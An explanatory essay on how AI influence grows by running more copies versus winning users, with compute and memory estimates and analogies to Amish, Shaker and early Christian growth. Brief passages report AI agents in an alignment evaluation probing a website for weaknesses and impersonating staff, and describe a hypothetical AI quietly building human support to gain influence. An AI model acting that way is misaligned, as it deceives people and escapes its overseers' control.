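# Growth of AI influence by copying and by adoption

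## What it means for AI influence to grow by copying or by adoption

An AI system can gain influence when its operator runs more copies of it, or when more people come to use it, trust it and speak up for it. Suppose the company behind such a system has a fixed budget for the coming year. It could run ten thousand more agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps, with tools such as a web browser), or it could spend the same money on serving a million more people and winning them over. Which choice adds more influence, and which adds it faster?

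On 2025 figures, running 10,000 agents costs roughly the same as serving a million users. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model that year, typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens (small units of text, often parts of words) for a programming task that takes a person an hour, according to *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Ten thousand agents working eight-hour days would therefore use 8 to 80 billion tokens a day. For users, Epoch assumed about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day in September 2025, at 4,000 tokens each. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the list of OpenAI's announcements in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). That is about 20,000 tokens a day per user, or 20 billion for a million users. At Epoch's price of $10 per million tokens, the agents cost $80,000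 to $800,000 a day and the users about $200,000. These figures are rough, since the message length is an assumption and agents running around the clock would use three times as many tokens, but the costs are close enough to make either option a realistic choice.

Influence here means the extent to which an AI system's outputs change what people and institutions decide and what resources are used for. An instance is one running copy of an AI model, with its own task and share of a chip's time and memory. Influence grows by copying when more instances are run, and by adoption when more people and institutions use, trust or speak for the system.

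### Why a head count is only a proxy

Nobody can measure influence in this sense directly, so people count instances or users instead. Both counts can mislead badly.

The number of AI instances is an incomplete measure of AI influence. Epoch estimated that OpenAI had the hardware in 2025 to run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The interval is wide partly because it is unclear how many tokens equal a day of human work. Epoch also warns against reading the figure as 7 million jobs done, since the models of the time could not do many of the tasks that make up a job. Even with an exact count, we would not know what the instances were doing, and a thousand agents that write reports nobody opens have less influence than one whose summary a minister reads before a vote.

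User counts have the same problem. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026, but that figure doesn't show what they do with the product, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out. Someone who asks for a recipe adds as much to the total as someone who asks whether to leave a job. Revenue gives a rough idea of how much user counts can differ from actual use. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users and takes in $10 billion a quarter, while Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed about 40 million paying customers and took in $17 billion in its last quarter, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Revenue is also only a proxy, since a chatbot that shapes how millions of people vote might earn very little.

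An AI system could get nearly all the views and still fail to persuade half of its readers. *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (2024) illustrates this with a simulation in which artificial agents, some built to resemble humans and some to resemble AIs, exchanged messages and updated their beliefs. The AI-like agents got 80% to 95% of the views when they had faster messaging, faster evolution and more influence over the recommendation algorithm. Agents designed for propaganda typically convinced about 50% of the simulated humans to adopt extreme beliefs, and up to 85% when those humans believed only a few channels. The designers chose the AIs' advantages, so these percentages don't predict effects on real audiences.

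### What one more instance needs

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set once, during training. To run the model, chips must hold the weights in fast memory. The model writes one token at a time, and each token requires a pass of arithmetic through the weights. For GPT-5, Epoch guesses that 50 to 300 billion weights are used for each token, at two operations per weight, or 100 to 600 billion operations per token.

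An instance also needs its own working memory. Before it can answer, the chips run the whole prompt through the model and store the intermediate results, which engineers call the KV cache. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* describes how one NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips, does this for many users' conversations in parallel. The conversations all share the loaded weights, so if a rack has room to spare, one more instance needs only its own working memory and chip time. If the rack is full, the next instance needs a new rack with the weights loaded again. In Epoch's model, either arithmetic or moving data out of memory can be the bottleneck, because each step takes as long as the slower of the two.

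What the extra instance does not need is training. Developers commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of chips, whereas a loaded copy needs only a few dozen, a property that Epoch AI calls "train-once-deploy-many". It puts this in a formula. Let T be the compute (the capacity of AI chips, memory included) that goes into training a model, and I the compute that goes into running it. Output is then

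f(T, I) = g(T) · I

where g(T) stands for how much the trained model gets done per unit of running compute. Leave T alone, double I, and output doubles, because twice as many copies of the same model do twice as much work. A company that wants to double its staff of human engineers has no such shortcut, since every new engineer needs years of schooling.

The formula leaves out prices, as Epoch acknowledges. If the second ten thousand agents produce the same kind of market analysis as the first ten thousand, the analysis gets cheaper and the doubled output is worth less than twice as much. This probably reduces influence more than revenue, because a manager who has already read one summary has little use for a second. Still, developers can run many copies of a trained model. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the resources used to train a powerful model could afterwards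 run millions of instances of it, and *Counting AGIs* opens with that passage.

### Doubling times and ceilings

Growth is exponential when a quantity grows by the same percentage in every period, so that the amount it adds gets larger as it gets larger. The handiest way to describe it is the doubling time D, the time the quantity needs to double at its current rate. Starting from N₀, the quantity after time t is

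N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/D)

If 10,000 agents double in number every six months, there will be 40,000 after one year, 160,000 after two and more than 10 million after five. Growing by 10% a month is almost the same as doubling every seven months, though it sounds slower.

No real quantity does this forever. A ceiling is the level at which growth must stop: all the available chips, say, or all the possible users. The textbook equation for growth towards a ceiling K is

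dN/dt = r · N · (1 − N/K)

where r is the growth rate at the start. While N is tiny the bracket is close to 1 and the growth looks exponential. As N nears K, the bracket shrinks to nothing and growth with it.

Suppose 10,000 people in a city of one million use a new assistant, and the ratio of users to non-users doubles every month, as the equation gives for a suitable r. After three months about 75,000 people use it, close to the 80,000 there would be if the number of users doubled every month. After seven months 564,000 people use it, whereas doubling the number of users would give 1.28 million, more than the city's population. After ten months 912,000 people use it, and few non-users remain.

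It is nearly impossible to tell from the early part of such a curve where the ceiling lies. ChatGPT is an example. Its weekly users went from 100 million in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025, according to IT之家's list, which is three doublings in 23 months. Over the following year the number grew only by half, to 1.2 billion, a doubling time of around 20 months. That looks like growth slowing before a ceiling, but 200 million of those users arrived within two months in the late summer of 2026, a pace that gives a doubling time of under eight months. In December OpenAI was still saying "more than 1.2 billion". These are round numbers that a company announces when it suits the company, and they fit several curves.

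The limit on copying rises as chip makers ship more every quarter. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could hold 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Adoption is limited by the number of people, which barely changes from year to year, though each person can hand over more decisions to AI.

### Whose influence grows

"AI influence is growing" can describe at least three situations, and they differ in who does the pushing.

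Most of the growth so far comes from companies deploying their products. With OpenAI's "dots", personal agents introduced in September 2026, copying and adoption happen together, because each new user also means a new running agent. Each dot is always on, acts without a prompt and gets its own cloud computer for tasks on the web, and dots are on by default in Enterprise workspaces. The influence here belongs mainly to people, because OpenAI decides how the model behaves and the customer decides what it works on. Kobi Hackenburg of the UK's AI Security Institute and his co-authors found in June 2026 that frontier models out-persuade expert humans. In a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), they wrote that the open question is "how, where, and on whose behalf this capability will be exercised". That question can usually be answered while a company is deploying a product to order.

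If a model acts outside its instructions and diverts chips, money or other people's attention to ends that neither its developer nor its user chose, its own influence grows, and its developer may well lose some. But a model can also misbehave without gaining influence, as in three events from October 2026 covered in a 13 November entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the institute's reports. During an outside party's alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend), AI agents probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff. They reached no private data.

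A model could in principle also gain influence of its own through adoption. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes a scenario in which an AI with a long planning horizon chooses not to seek physical power and instead builds broad human support, while institutions and cultural values shift in its favor over time. The scenario is hypothetical, and no actual case supports it yet. It still poses a problem, because its early years would look from the outside a lot like the rise of a popular product.

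The remaining case is a persona that users pass on. A persona is a stable character that a model plays, and anyone can recreate it on another model from a text description. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) went through hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts and described users who spread such characters by sharing short prompts ("seeds") and longer files that define a particular persona ("spores"), often carrying them over to other companies' models. Her evidence is her own reading of public posts, so it can't be used to estimate how common this is among all ChatGPT users.

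This growth hardly adds to the company's influence, since the character can leave for a competitor. Lopez thinks the persona is the real agent and the model is more like the soil it grows in. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay on the same cases, argues instead that the thing that reproduces is a pattern of information living in both models and people, and that the persona is closer to a symptom. If the essay is right, a persona may sincerely want nothing but friendship while the pattern behind it spreads aggressively, so asking the persona about its intentions would not show how the pattern behaves.

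A persona is also hard to treat as a single actor because its instances can come to hold incompatible beliefs. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophy paper on how to tell one AI mind from another, imagines two users who talk to two instances of the same persona and credibly tell them incompatible things about recent events. If the persona were a single mind, it would believe both. Instances of one model share a character, but by default they don't share memories or plans. When their influence is coherent, it is usually because a company, a user community or a shared file has coordinated them.

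### A copy costs money and a convert brings some

Somebody has to pay for a copy for as long as it runs. A convert, meaning a person the system has won over, already has an income, a vote, and friends and colleagues, none of which the system's owner had to pay for. Serving that person still takes some compute, so the advantage of gaining a convert over running another copy depends on how much that compute costs.

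Anthropic's accounts, public since it filed to sell shares in October 2026, allow a rough estimate of how much revenue is left after serving customers. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $2.38 billion on serving customers who paid it $16.29 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That leaves about 85 cents of each dollar, or 66 cents after partner fees and marketing. Customers' payments also helped fund many copies they didn't use themselves, since at least $5.93 billion of the company's compute bill went to training, research and internal use, by the same outlet's estimate. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that for every $100 a group of customers spent a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900, even after subtracting those who cut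 back or left.

This is recent, however. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic kept only 12 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, and 2 cents after partner fees and marketing, so a convert then brought in almost no net money. Many converts still bring in none. ChatGPT has more than 100 million payers among its 1.2 billion weekly users, so roughly one user in twelve pays, and the rest use compute without paying. The votes and contacts of nonpaying users may matter more for influence than twenty dollars a month.

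Copies can earn money, but only if someone buys their work, and a person or firm that buys the work has adopted the system. In Epoch's example, an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 from a human engineer and $1 to $10 from GPT-5, so an instance that does such work covers its own cost many times over. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office tasks. Investors' money can let copying run ahead of adoption for a while, but in the long run copying needs customers, unless the copies' work directly produces something the owner can use, such as better models.

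Adoption depends in turn on copying. Anthropic's filing describes customer demand that exceeds the available compute, and a would-be user who keeps running into usage limits has not really adopted the AI.

The asymmetry also creates a risk for Anthropic, which must pay for its compute whatever happens, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost about $103 billion a year once the hardware arrives. That is more than twice its annualized revenue in spring 2026, and about one and a half times its annualized revenue later that year, when it reached $17 billion a quarter.

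## Growth by birth and by conversion in human populations

Religious groups grow when members raise children who stay and when outsiders join, just as AI influence grows by copying and by adoption. The Amish, a Christian community in North America, grow almost entirely through their children. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, depended on recruits. Early Christianity grew in both ways, in proportions that nobody can now measure.

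### Learning from parents, peers and teachers

Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, two Stanford geneticists, published the first mathematical models of cultural transmission in 1973 (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024, *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution*). In their 1981 book, *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*, they distinguished three ways a belief or habit passes between people. Transmission is vertical when children learn from their parents, horizontal when people learn from their peers, and oblique when they learn from unrelated members of an older generation, such as teachers.

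Vertical transmission, or learning from parents, is slow. In Stanford News' *Q&A with Stanford's Marcus Feldman on the extension of biology through culture*, Feldman called it "very conservative" in its rate of change. A belief that passes only from parents to children can increase its share of the population only if believers have more children than other people, or if their children are more likely to keep their parents' beliefs. If believers have 10% more children, their share grows by at most 10% in a generation.

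How much children take from their parents depends on the belief. A 1982 survey by Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues found that students resembled their parents most in religion (a correlation of 0.57) and politics (0.32), while correlations with friends were 0.05 to 0.20. Tamariz, Walker and colleagues (2026) report those figures in *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, and found a similar pattern in their own survey of 1,905 Australian students and 4,000 of their relatives and friends. Religiosity and politics were among the traits that ran most strongly in families, while music, reading and media habits ran more weakly. Resemblance doesn't prove transmission, because parents also share genes with their children and people choose friends who are like them. Still, births should matter a lot for the growth of a church and much less for that of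 a piece of software, because software use is probably more like music and media habits.

In one-to-many transmission, a single teacher, leader or broadcaster reaches many people. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman found that a new trait spreads faster this way than when each person passes it to one or a few others, as Buskes (2016) explains in *Light Will Be Thrown*. Hewlett, De Silvestri and Guglielmino (2002), in *Semes and Genes in Africa*, describe vertical transmission, from parent to child, as slow and one-to-many transmission as especially favorable to rapid change.

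In *Rates of cultural change and patterns of cultural accumulation in stochastic models*, Aoki, Lehmann and Feldman (2011) simulated small groups in which one person started with a new trait. They measured how long the trait took to reach everyone, in the cases where it did. In a group of 25, it took an average of 24 generations when each newborn copied a random member, and about 4 when every newborn copied the same teacher and that teacher had the new trait. In a group of 125, the figures were 124 and about 6. Copying a parent gives the same results as copying a random member if all parents have the same number of children.

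But a teacher also blocks most other people's ideas. In the group of 25, a new trait took over 52% of the time if it started with the teacher and 2% of the time if it started with any one of the others. The average over all 25 people is 4%, the same chance a new trait has when newborns copy at random. So one-to-many transmission makes some traits spread much faster, but the culture as a whole doesn't change faster unless teachers come up with more new ideas than other people do.

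Seki and Ihara (2012), in *The Rate of Cultural Change in One-to-Many Social Transmission*, dropped the assumption that all traits are equally easy to keep. When new traits tended to be better than old ones at surviving or keeping their carriers, a new trait replaced the old one 22.5% of the time with person-to-person copying and only 5.7% of the time with a teacher. When new traits tended to be worse, the teacher gave them a slight advantage, 2.9% against 2.4%. A single source with a large audience is therefore most useful for spreading things that people would otherwise drop. These models describe groups the size of a hunter-gatherer band, and Aoki and colleagues warn that their values are only useful for comparing modes of transmission.

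### One equation for both channels

A single equation can hold births and conversions together:

dN/dt = (b − d)N + kN(1 − N/P) − mN

N is the number of members and P the whole population, members included. The left side is the change in membership per year.

The term (b − d)N covers births and deaths. If there are 3 births and 1 death a year per 100 members, b − d is 2% a year.

The term kN(1 − N/P) gives the number of conversions a year. It has the same form as the equation for growth towards a ceiling, with k as the starting rate and the whole population, P, as the ceiling. The factor in brackets is the share of the population that has not joined, so when half the population belongs, each member wins k/2 converts a year.

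The last term, mN, covers members who leave. Since m is a rate per member, it cancels births or conversions one for one.

Take a group of 10,000 in a country of one million, with b − d at 2%, k at 5% and m at 2%. In the first year it gains 200 members by births and 495 by conversion, and loses 200 who leave. When the group has 600,000 members, births bring in 12,000 a year and so do conversions, because only 40% of the country is left to convert. Beyond that point births are the larger source. In general, conversions exceed births as long as

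N/P < 1 − (b − d)/k

and if k is smaller than b − d, births dominate from the start.

The equation becomes inaccurate when a group with many children grows into a large part of the country. It treats P as fixed, which allows N to exceed P, an impossible result. In reality, the group's own children add to P. The error is small for a small group over a few decades.

John Hayward, a mathematician at the University of Glamorgan, built a model of church growth from the same parts, with births, deaths, conversion and "reversion" (leaving the church). In *Modelling Church Growth* (Hayward, 2001), everyone who joins recruits for life. *Mathematical Modeling of Church Growth* (Hayward, 2018) assumes that only some believers, the "enthusiasts", recruit, and that they do so for a limited time, then stay in the church without recruiting.

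To keep growing by conversion, a group then needs each enthusiast to produce, on average, more than one new enthusiast before their own enthusiasm fades. Suppose each enthusiast wins one convert every two years and every convert becomes an enthusiast. If enthusiasm lasts three years, each enthusiast produces 1.5 successors and the church grows like an epidemic. If it lasts eighteen months, each produces 0.75 and growth dies out, even though almost the whole country is still unconverted. The equation above leaves this out because k doesn't depend on how long ago people joined.

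The conversion term also appears outside the study of churches. *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution* (Wakano, Ohtsuki and colleagues, 2025) uses a term of the same form in a model of how knowledge passes from person to person, and connects it with models of infectious disease.

### The Amish

The Amish come as close as any large group to growing by births alone. Their North American population was about 421,200 in June 2026, up from 318,390 in 2017, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026). The count covers all Amish who use horse-and-buggy transport, the largest group being the Old Order Amish. Couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of those children join the church as young adults. Too few outsiders have joined to affect this growth noticeably.

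Five children per couple and 85% retention are enough to explain the growth. They give 4.25 new members for every two parents, so each generation is a bit more than twice the size of the one before. Growth since 2017 has been 3.1% a year, or a doubling every 22 years. These rates match if a generation lasts about 24 years, which is plausible for people who marry young.

Elizabethtown College gives a doubling time of about 20 years for the Amish population. Donnermeyer (2015), in *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish*, complained that such figures often come without a source and that some are based on the number of church districts rather than the number of people. In the 2026 data, the two measures give very different results. The number of districts grew by 5.5% over the past year, which would mean doubling every 13 years, while the estimated population grew by 2.5%, which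 would mean doubling every 28. One year is too short to trust either number. Over the nine years since 2017, the growth rates correspond to doubling every 19 years for districts and every 22 for people. Most of the measures in *How Do I Count Thee?*, which also counts settlements, households and ordained men, give doubling times within a few years of 20.

Amish growth by birth doesn't depend on how many non-Amish people are left, because having Amish neighbors doesn't make a couple less likely to have another child. It has other limits, such as the price of farmland, which is one reason families founded 43 new settlements in the past year.

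### The Shakers

For a celibate group b is zero, and the equation becomes

dN/dt = N · [k(1 − N/P) − d − m]

To stay the same size, a community must replace every member who dies or leaves with a recruit. If 5% of members die or leave each year, a community of 4,000 needs 200 recruits a year.

For about 75 years the Shakers grew more than twice as fast as the Amish, doubling every eight to ten years. Their leader, Ann Lee, sailed from England to New York in 1774 with eight followers, and historians estimate that membership peaked at about 2,000 to 6,000 around the middle of the 19th century. It has since halved every 16 to 19 years on average, depending on the estimate of the peak, and two or three Shakers remain today, at Sabbathday Lake in Maine.

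A group that relies on conversion can collapse while nearly everybody is still unconverted, as the Shakers did. Even 6,000 members would have been less than 0.03% of the 23 million people in the United States in 1850, so the bracket in the equation stayed practically 1. But k fell as fewer adults wanted to join and many of the orphans and other children whom the Shakers brought up left when they were old enough to choose. As recruits became scarce, the community aged, which raised d and meant that fewer members were young enough to attract anyone.

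### Early Christianity

The sociologist Rodney Stark worked out the best-known growth curve for a religion in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996). He assumed 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and growth of 40% per decade, which doubles the number about every 21 years. That gives 6.3 million by the year 300 and about 34 million by 350, more than half of the roughly 60 million people in the Roman Empire.

Stark assumed the 40% rate because it connects his starting number with the 5 to 7.5 million Christians that other scholars had suggested for the year 300, and because it is close to the 43% per decade that the Mormon church had averaged over a century. He also argued that Christians had more children than pagans and survived epidemics better, so his rate can't separate births from conversions.

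Historians have objected to both the inputs and the shape of the curve. Keith Hopkins, who did a very similar calculation in 1998, stressed that no ancient source contains anything like a membership count, so the starting and ending figures are guesses. Bart Ehrman argued in *The Triumph of Christianity* (2018) that a constant rate is implausible and that the church probably grew much faster in its first decades than afterwards.

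Small changes in the rate also make a large difference over 310 years. At 30% per decade, Stark's 1,000 Christians become 3.4 million by 350, and at 50% they become 288 million, nearly five times the population of the empire. Stark picked 40% to make the curve pass through a believable number in the year 300, so the fact that it does is weak evidence for that rate.

The constant rate is also a problem because, if most of the growth came from conversion, growth should have slowed as pagans became scarce. The table compares Stark's curve with one whose growth rate starts the same and falls according to the bracket in the equation, for an empire of 60 million and growth by conversion only.

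| Year | Constant 40% per decade | Slowing as the unconverted run out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| 200 | 218,000 | 217,000 |
| 300 | 6.3 million | 5.7 million |
| 350 | 34 million | 22 million |
| 400 | 182 million | 45 million |

The two columns are nearly the same for 260 years, but by 350 they differ by 12 million people. Stark stopped at 350, and the last row shows why the curve couldn't have gone on much longer.

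Modern data on religious switching fit the slowing curve fairly well. *A mathematical model of social group competition* (2010) covers 85 data sets on changes in religious affiliation, mostly about people leaving religion. In its simplest case the share x of people in a group changes as

dx/dt = c · x(1 − x)(2u − 1)

where u, between 0 and 1, is how useful people think it is to belong and c sets the pace. If u is above one half, the group grows along the same S-shaped curve as the conversion term, and below one half it shrinks. On this model nearly 70% of the Dutch would have no religious affiliation by the middle of the century. The model holds u constant, though, so it can't predict a sudden change in how attractive a group is.

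### How fast each route can go

The Amish double about every 22 years, and by Stark's estimate early Christians doubled about every 21. The similarity is mostly a coincidence, because the two rates have different limits.

A population can't grow much faster through births than the Amish already do. If every couple had ten children and all the children stayed in the group, each generation would be five times as large as the last, but with 24 years between generations the group would still need about ten years to double. Conversion can be faster because a convert can bring in a friend the following week, while a child takes some twenty years to become a parent. Biology therefore doesn't prevent a movement from doubling in a year.

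However, growth by conversion slows as fewer people remain to convert. Starting at Stark's rate, a group that grows only by conversion doubles in 21 years while it is tiny. Once half the population belongs, it is growing at a rate that would double it every 41 years, and at 90%, every 206 years. A birth rate doesn't fall in this way. A group that grows faster in the first decades can therefore be growing more slowly a century later, if it has few children and has already converted most of the people it could reach.

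### Where the analogy with AI fails

Copying an AI looks like birth, and adoption looks like conversion. The second comparison holds up better than the first.

A new instance needs no childhood, since the model is already trained, so the twenty years that limit the Amish have no counterpart. Nor does an instance need parents. In the equation, births are proportional to N, because people have children. The number of instances depends on the compute available for running them:

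N = C/c

where C is that compute and c is what one instance uses. If C doubles, N can double, whether the operator had ten instances or ten million before. Existing copies affect the number of new ones only through money, when they earn revenue that buys more chips. The growth rate of copies is then a matter of budgets and chip deliveries, up to the ceiling on compute, and a birth rate borrowed from demography would say nothing about it.

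Deaths differ even more. The Amish lose people through thousands of separate deaths and decisions to leave, so d and m are fairly steady from year to year. Instances of one model often have the same operator, who can switch them all off at once. No human population has a death rate that can jump from almost nothing to 100% because of one decision. After a shutdown, the people who adopted the system keep their habits and can take them to another product, as users already do with personas.

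Gabora (2018), in *Why Cognitive Science is Needed for a Viable Theoretical Framework*, objects to calling what children learn from their parents "vertical" transmission. An idea can go through many "generations" in a single conversation, and people pass on what they have learned during their lives, whereas biological lineages mostly discard acquired traits. AI instances are closer to biology in this respect, since by default a new instance doesn't inherit the memories of the others.

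The conversion term still makes sense for adoption, because satisfied users recommend a product to people who don't have it yet, and those people become scarcer as adoption spreads. But a person can use two chatbots at once, while few people belong to two churches, so one system can gain users without another losing them. A company can also advertise to everyone directly, so it can gain users even when it has none. Once people use the system, it works a lot like the teacher in Aoki and colleagues' model. When the developer updates the system, everyone who talks to it gets the new version, whether or not they would have picked it up from a friend.

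## Growth by copying: chips, memory and money

The formula N = C/c for the number of instances treats compute as a single quantity, which is a simplification. An AI chip can do a certain amount of arithmetic per second, has a certain amount of fast memory, and can read that memory at a certain speed. An instance needs some of all three, so the ceiling depends on which of them runs out first:

N = min(F/f, M/m, W/w)

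Here F is the number of operations per second the chips can do, M is their memory in bytes, and W is the number of bytes per second they can read from it. The lowercase letters f, m and w are the amounts one instance needs. If a set of chips has enough arithmetic for 3,000 instances but enough memory for only 1,400, it can run 1,400, and faster arithmetic wouldn't increase that number.

### Why memory often runs out first

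To write one token, the chips have to read the model's weights and the instance's entire working memory, but they do only a little arithmetic with each number they read. In May 2026 Epoch AI worked out how this affects Kimi K2.6, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on an NVL72 rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips. By Epoch's formulas, if 100 people each send a prompt of 8,000 tokens and get an answer of 1,000, the rack needs about 150 milliseconds for the arithmetic and about 920 for moving data in and out of memory. The rack can do both at once, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 80% of the time.

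Most of those 920 milliseconds go into reading the weights, which takes as long for 800 people as for 100. The operator can therefore add people with little slowdown until about 870 share the rack. Beyond that, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and every extra person slows down the others.

Agents need far more memory than that because their conversations are long and they keep going back to them. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, agents were using about five times as many tokens as humans in August 2026 (seven-day averages of 7.3 trillion and 1.4 trillion), according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. More than 85% of the agents' tokens were repeated text that the model had already processed. The chips don't have to process that text from scratch again, but they have to keep the results in memory.

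Based on Epoch's figures, Kimi K2.6 needs roughly 35 kilobytes of working memory for each token in the conversation, so an agent with a history of 262,000 tokens needs about 9 gigabytes. A GB200 rack has 12.9 terabytes of memory left after loading the weights, enough for about 1,400 such agents.

Reading speed is an even tighter limit. If each agent writes 35 tokens per second, which Epoch treats as the minimum acceptable speed, the rack must read those 9 gigabytes 35 times a second for every agent. At the speed Nvidia advertises, the rack could do this for about 1,700 agents. But when Epoch compared its formulas with 111 test runs on real hardware, the chips reached only about 30% of their advertised reading speed, compared with 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed.

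| What limits the rack | Agents it could run |
|---|---|
| Size of the memory | about 1,400 |
| Speed of reading the memory | about 500 |
| Speed of arithmetic | about 1,500 to 2,800 |

Operators can raise the middle figure with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. The rack then reads its memory once for several tokens instead of once for each. Epoch estimates that this roughly triples writing speed. That would raise the limit to around 1,500 agents, leaving memory size as the lowest limit, but only slightly.

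Memory size probably matters more than the table suggests, because agents spend a lot of time waiting. An agent waiting for a web page to load needs no arithmetic, but its 9 gigabytes stay in memory unless the operator moves them to slower storage.

AI companies can't easily get more memory by outbidding other buyers. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90%, by value, of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips. More memory for AI therefore has to come from new production, and Tom's Hardware reports that the manufacturer Micron expects memory shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028.

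### How many agents the chips could run

Epoch has estimated the ceiling in different ways, and the results range from a few million agents to almost two billion.

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of 7 million "digital workers" for OpenAI started with a calculation of tokens per day. Epoch assumed that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips for running models and that these chips reached 5% to 30% of their peak speed, which gave 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate calculation from the number of ChatGPT messages gave about 20 trillion, and Epoch settled on a median of 19 trillion.

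Converting tokens into workers was harder. People think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and at that rate OpenAI's tokens would equal 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed far more tokens than this rate implies to finish actual programming tasks, and by that measure the tokens equal 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two estimates. An older method it mentions divides a company's compute by the estimated computing power of a human brain, and gives only about 100,000 workers.

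By January 2026 the world had AI computing power equivalent to more than 15 million H100 chips, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If all the world's AI chips performed as Epoch thinks OpenAI's could, they would amount to about 220 million digital workers. The confidence interval would run from 12 million to 9 billion, so we can conclude little more than that the number is probably large.

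In May 2026, Epoch counted tokens instead of workers and avoided the conversion. It took all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million of them and roughly 40% of the world's compute, and asked how fast they could write if all of them ran Kimi K2.6. The answer depends heavily on the length of the prompt:

| Tokens in the prompt | Tokens written per second, worldwide | Instances at 35 tokens per second |
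|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

The last column is the middle one divided by 35. Epoch assumed that the chips process each prompt from scratch. Agents with a stored history mostly avoid this, so 14 million is too low for long-running agents.

The most recent estimate, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027. Li and Bye calculated how many GB300 chips manufacturers could build with that memory and multiplied this by the number of agents one chip can run at the same time, counting an agent as one session that never stops. The result for today's most capable models is 33 to 171 million agents. Running day and night, they would work as many hours per week as 140 to 720 million full-time employees.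 The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

The result depends most on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates a ceiling of 30 to 60 million agents if they all run Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1.9 billion if they run DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. Switching from Fable to DeepSeek raises the ceiling 30 to 60 times, about as much as three years of growth in the world's compute would. But a cheaper model may need more attempts at the same task, or fail at it altogether.

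Li and Bye counted hours and did not measure results. They point out that delays in building data centers could keep some of this hardware out of service. Many companies own the chips, so no single operator could use all of them. The estimate is still better suited to agents than the one from 2025, because it starts from the resource agents are most likely to run out of.

### How fast the ceiling rises

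Depending on what one counts, the capacity to run copies doubles every five to nine months.

| Quantity | Change per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of all AI chips, average since 2022 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Compute of the chips sold in a quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic of all AI chips, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6 times | 9 months |
| Memory reading speed of all AI chips | 4.1 times | 6 months |
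| Capacity to run agents, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 4.6 times | 5.5 months |
| Price of a fixed level of performance, since 2023 | falls 13-fold | halves every 3 months |

The figure of 3.3 comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and Epoch used a similar 3.4 in its May article. It is an average over several years, including an unusual 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the compute of newly sold chips surged that year and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, total compute will eventually grow at the same rate, because recent chips make up most of it. Total compute grew by a factor of 2.6 in the latest year, which suggests that this has already happened. For a forecast, nine months is therefore a better guess than seven for the doubling time of arithmetic.

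Memory has grown faster than arithmetic because chip makers have put more memory on each chip. Nvidia's H200, for example, does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has 76% more memory. Nvidia sold both under the same family name, so Epoch AI has to estimate how many of each were sold to total the memory on all chips sold.

The gap between 4.6 and 2.6 has the same cause. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measures chips by how many agents they can serve, using an index that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news article on the index, each simulated agent has 262,000 tokens of history in memory and adds about 1,000 new tokens with every request. On this measure one GB300 equals eight H200s, although its advantage in peak arithmetic is far smaller. By mid-2026,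 Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, had half of the world's peak arithmetic but 73% of its capacity to run agents.

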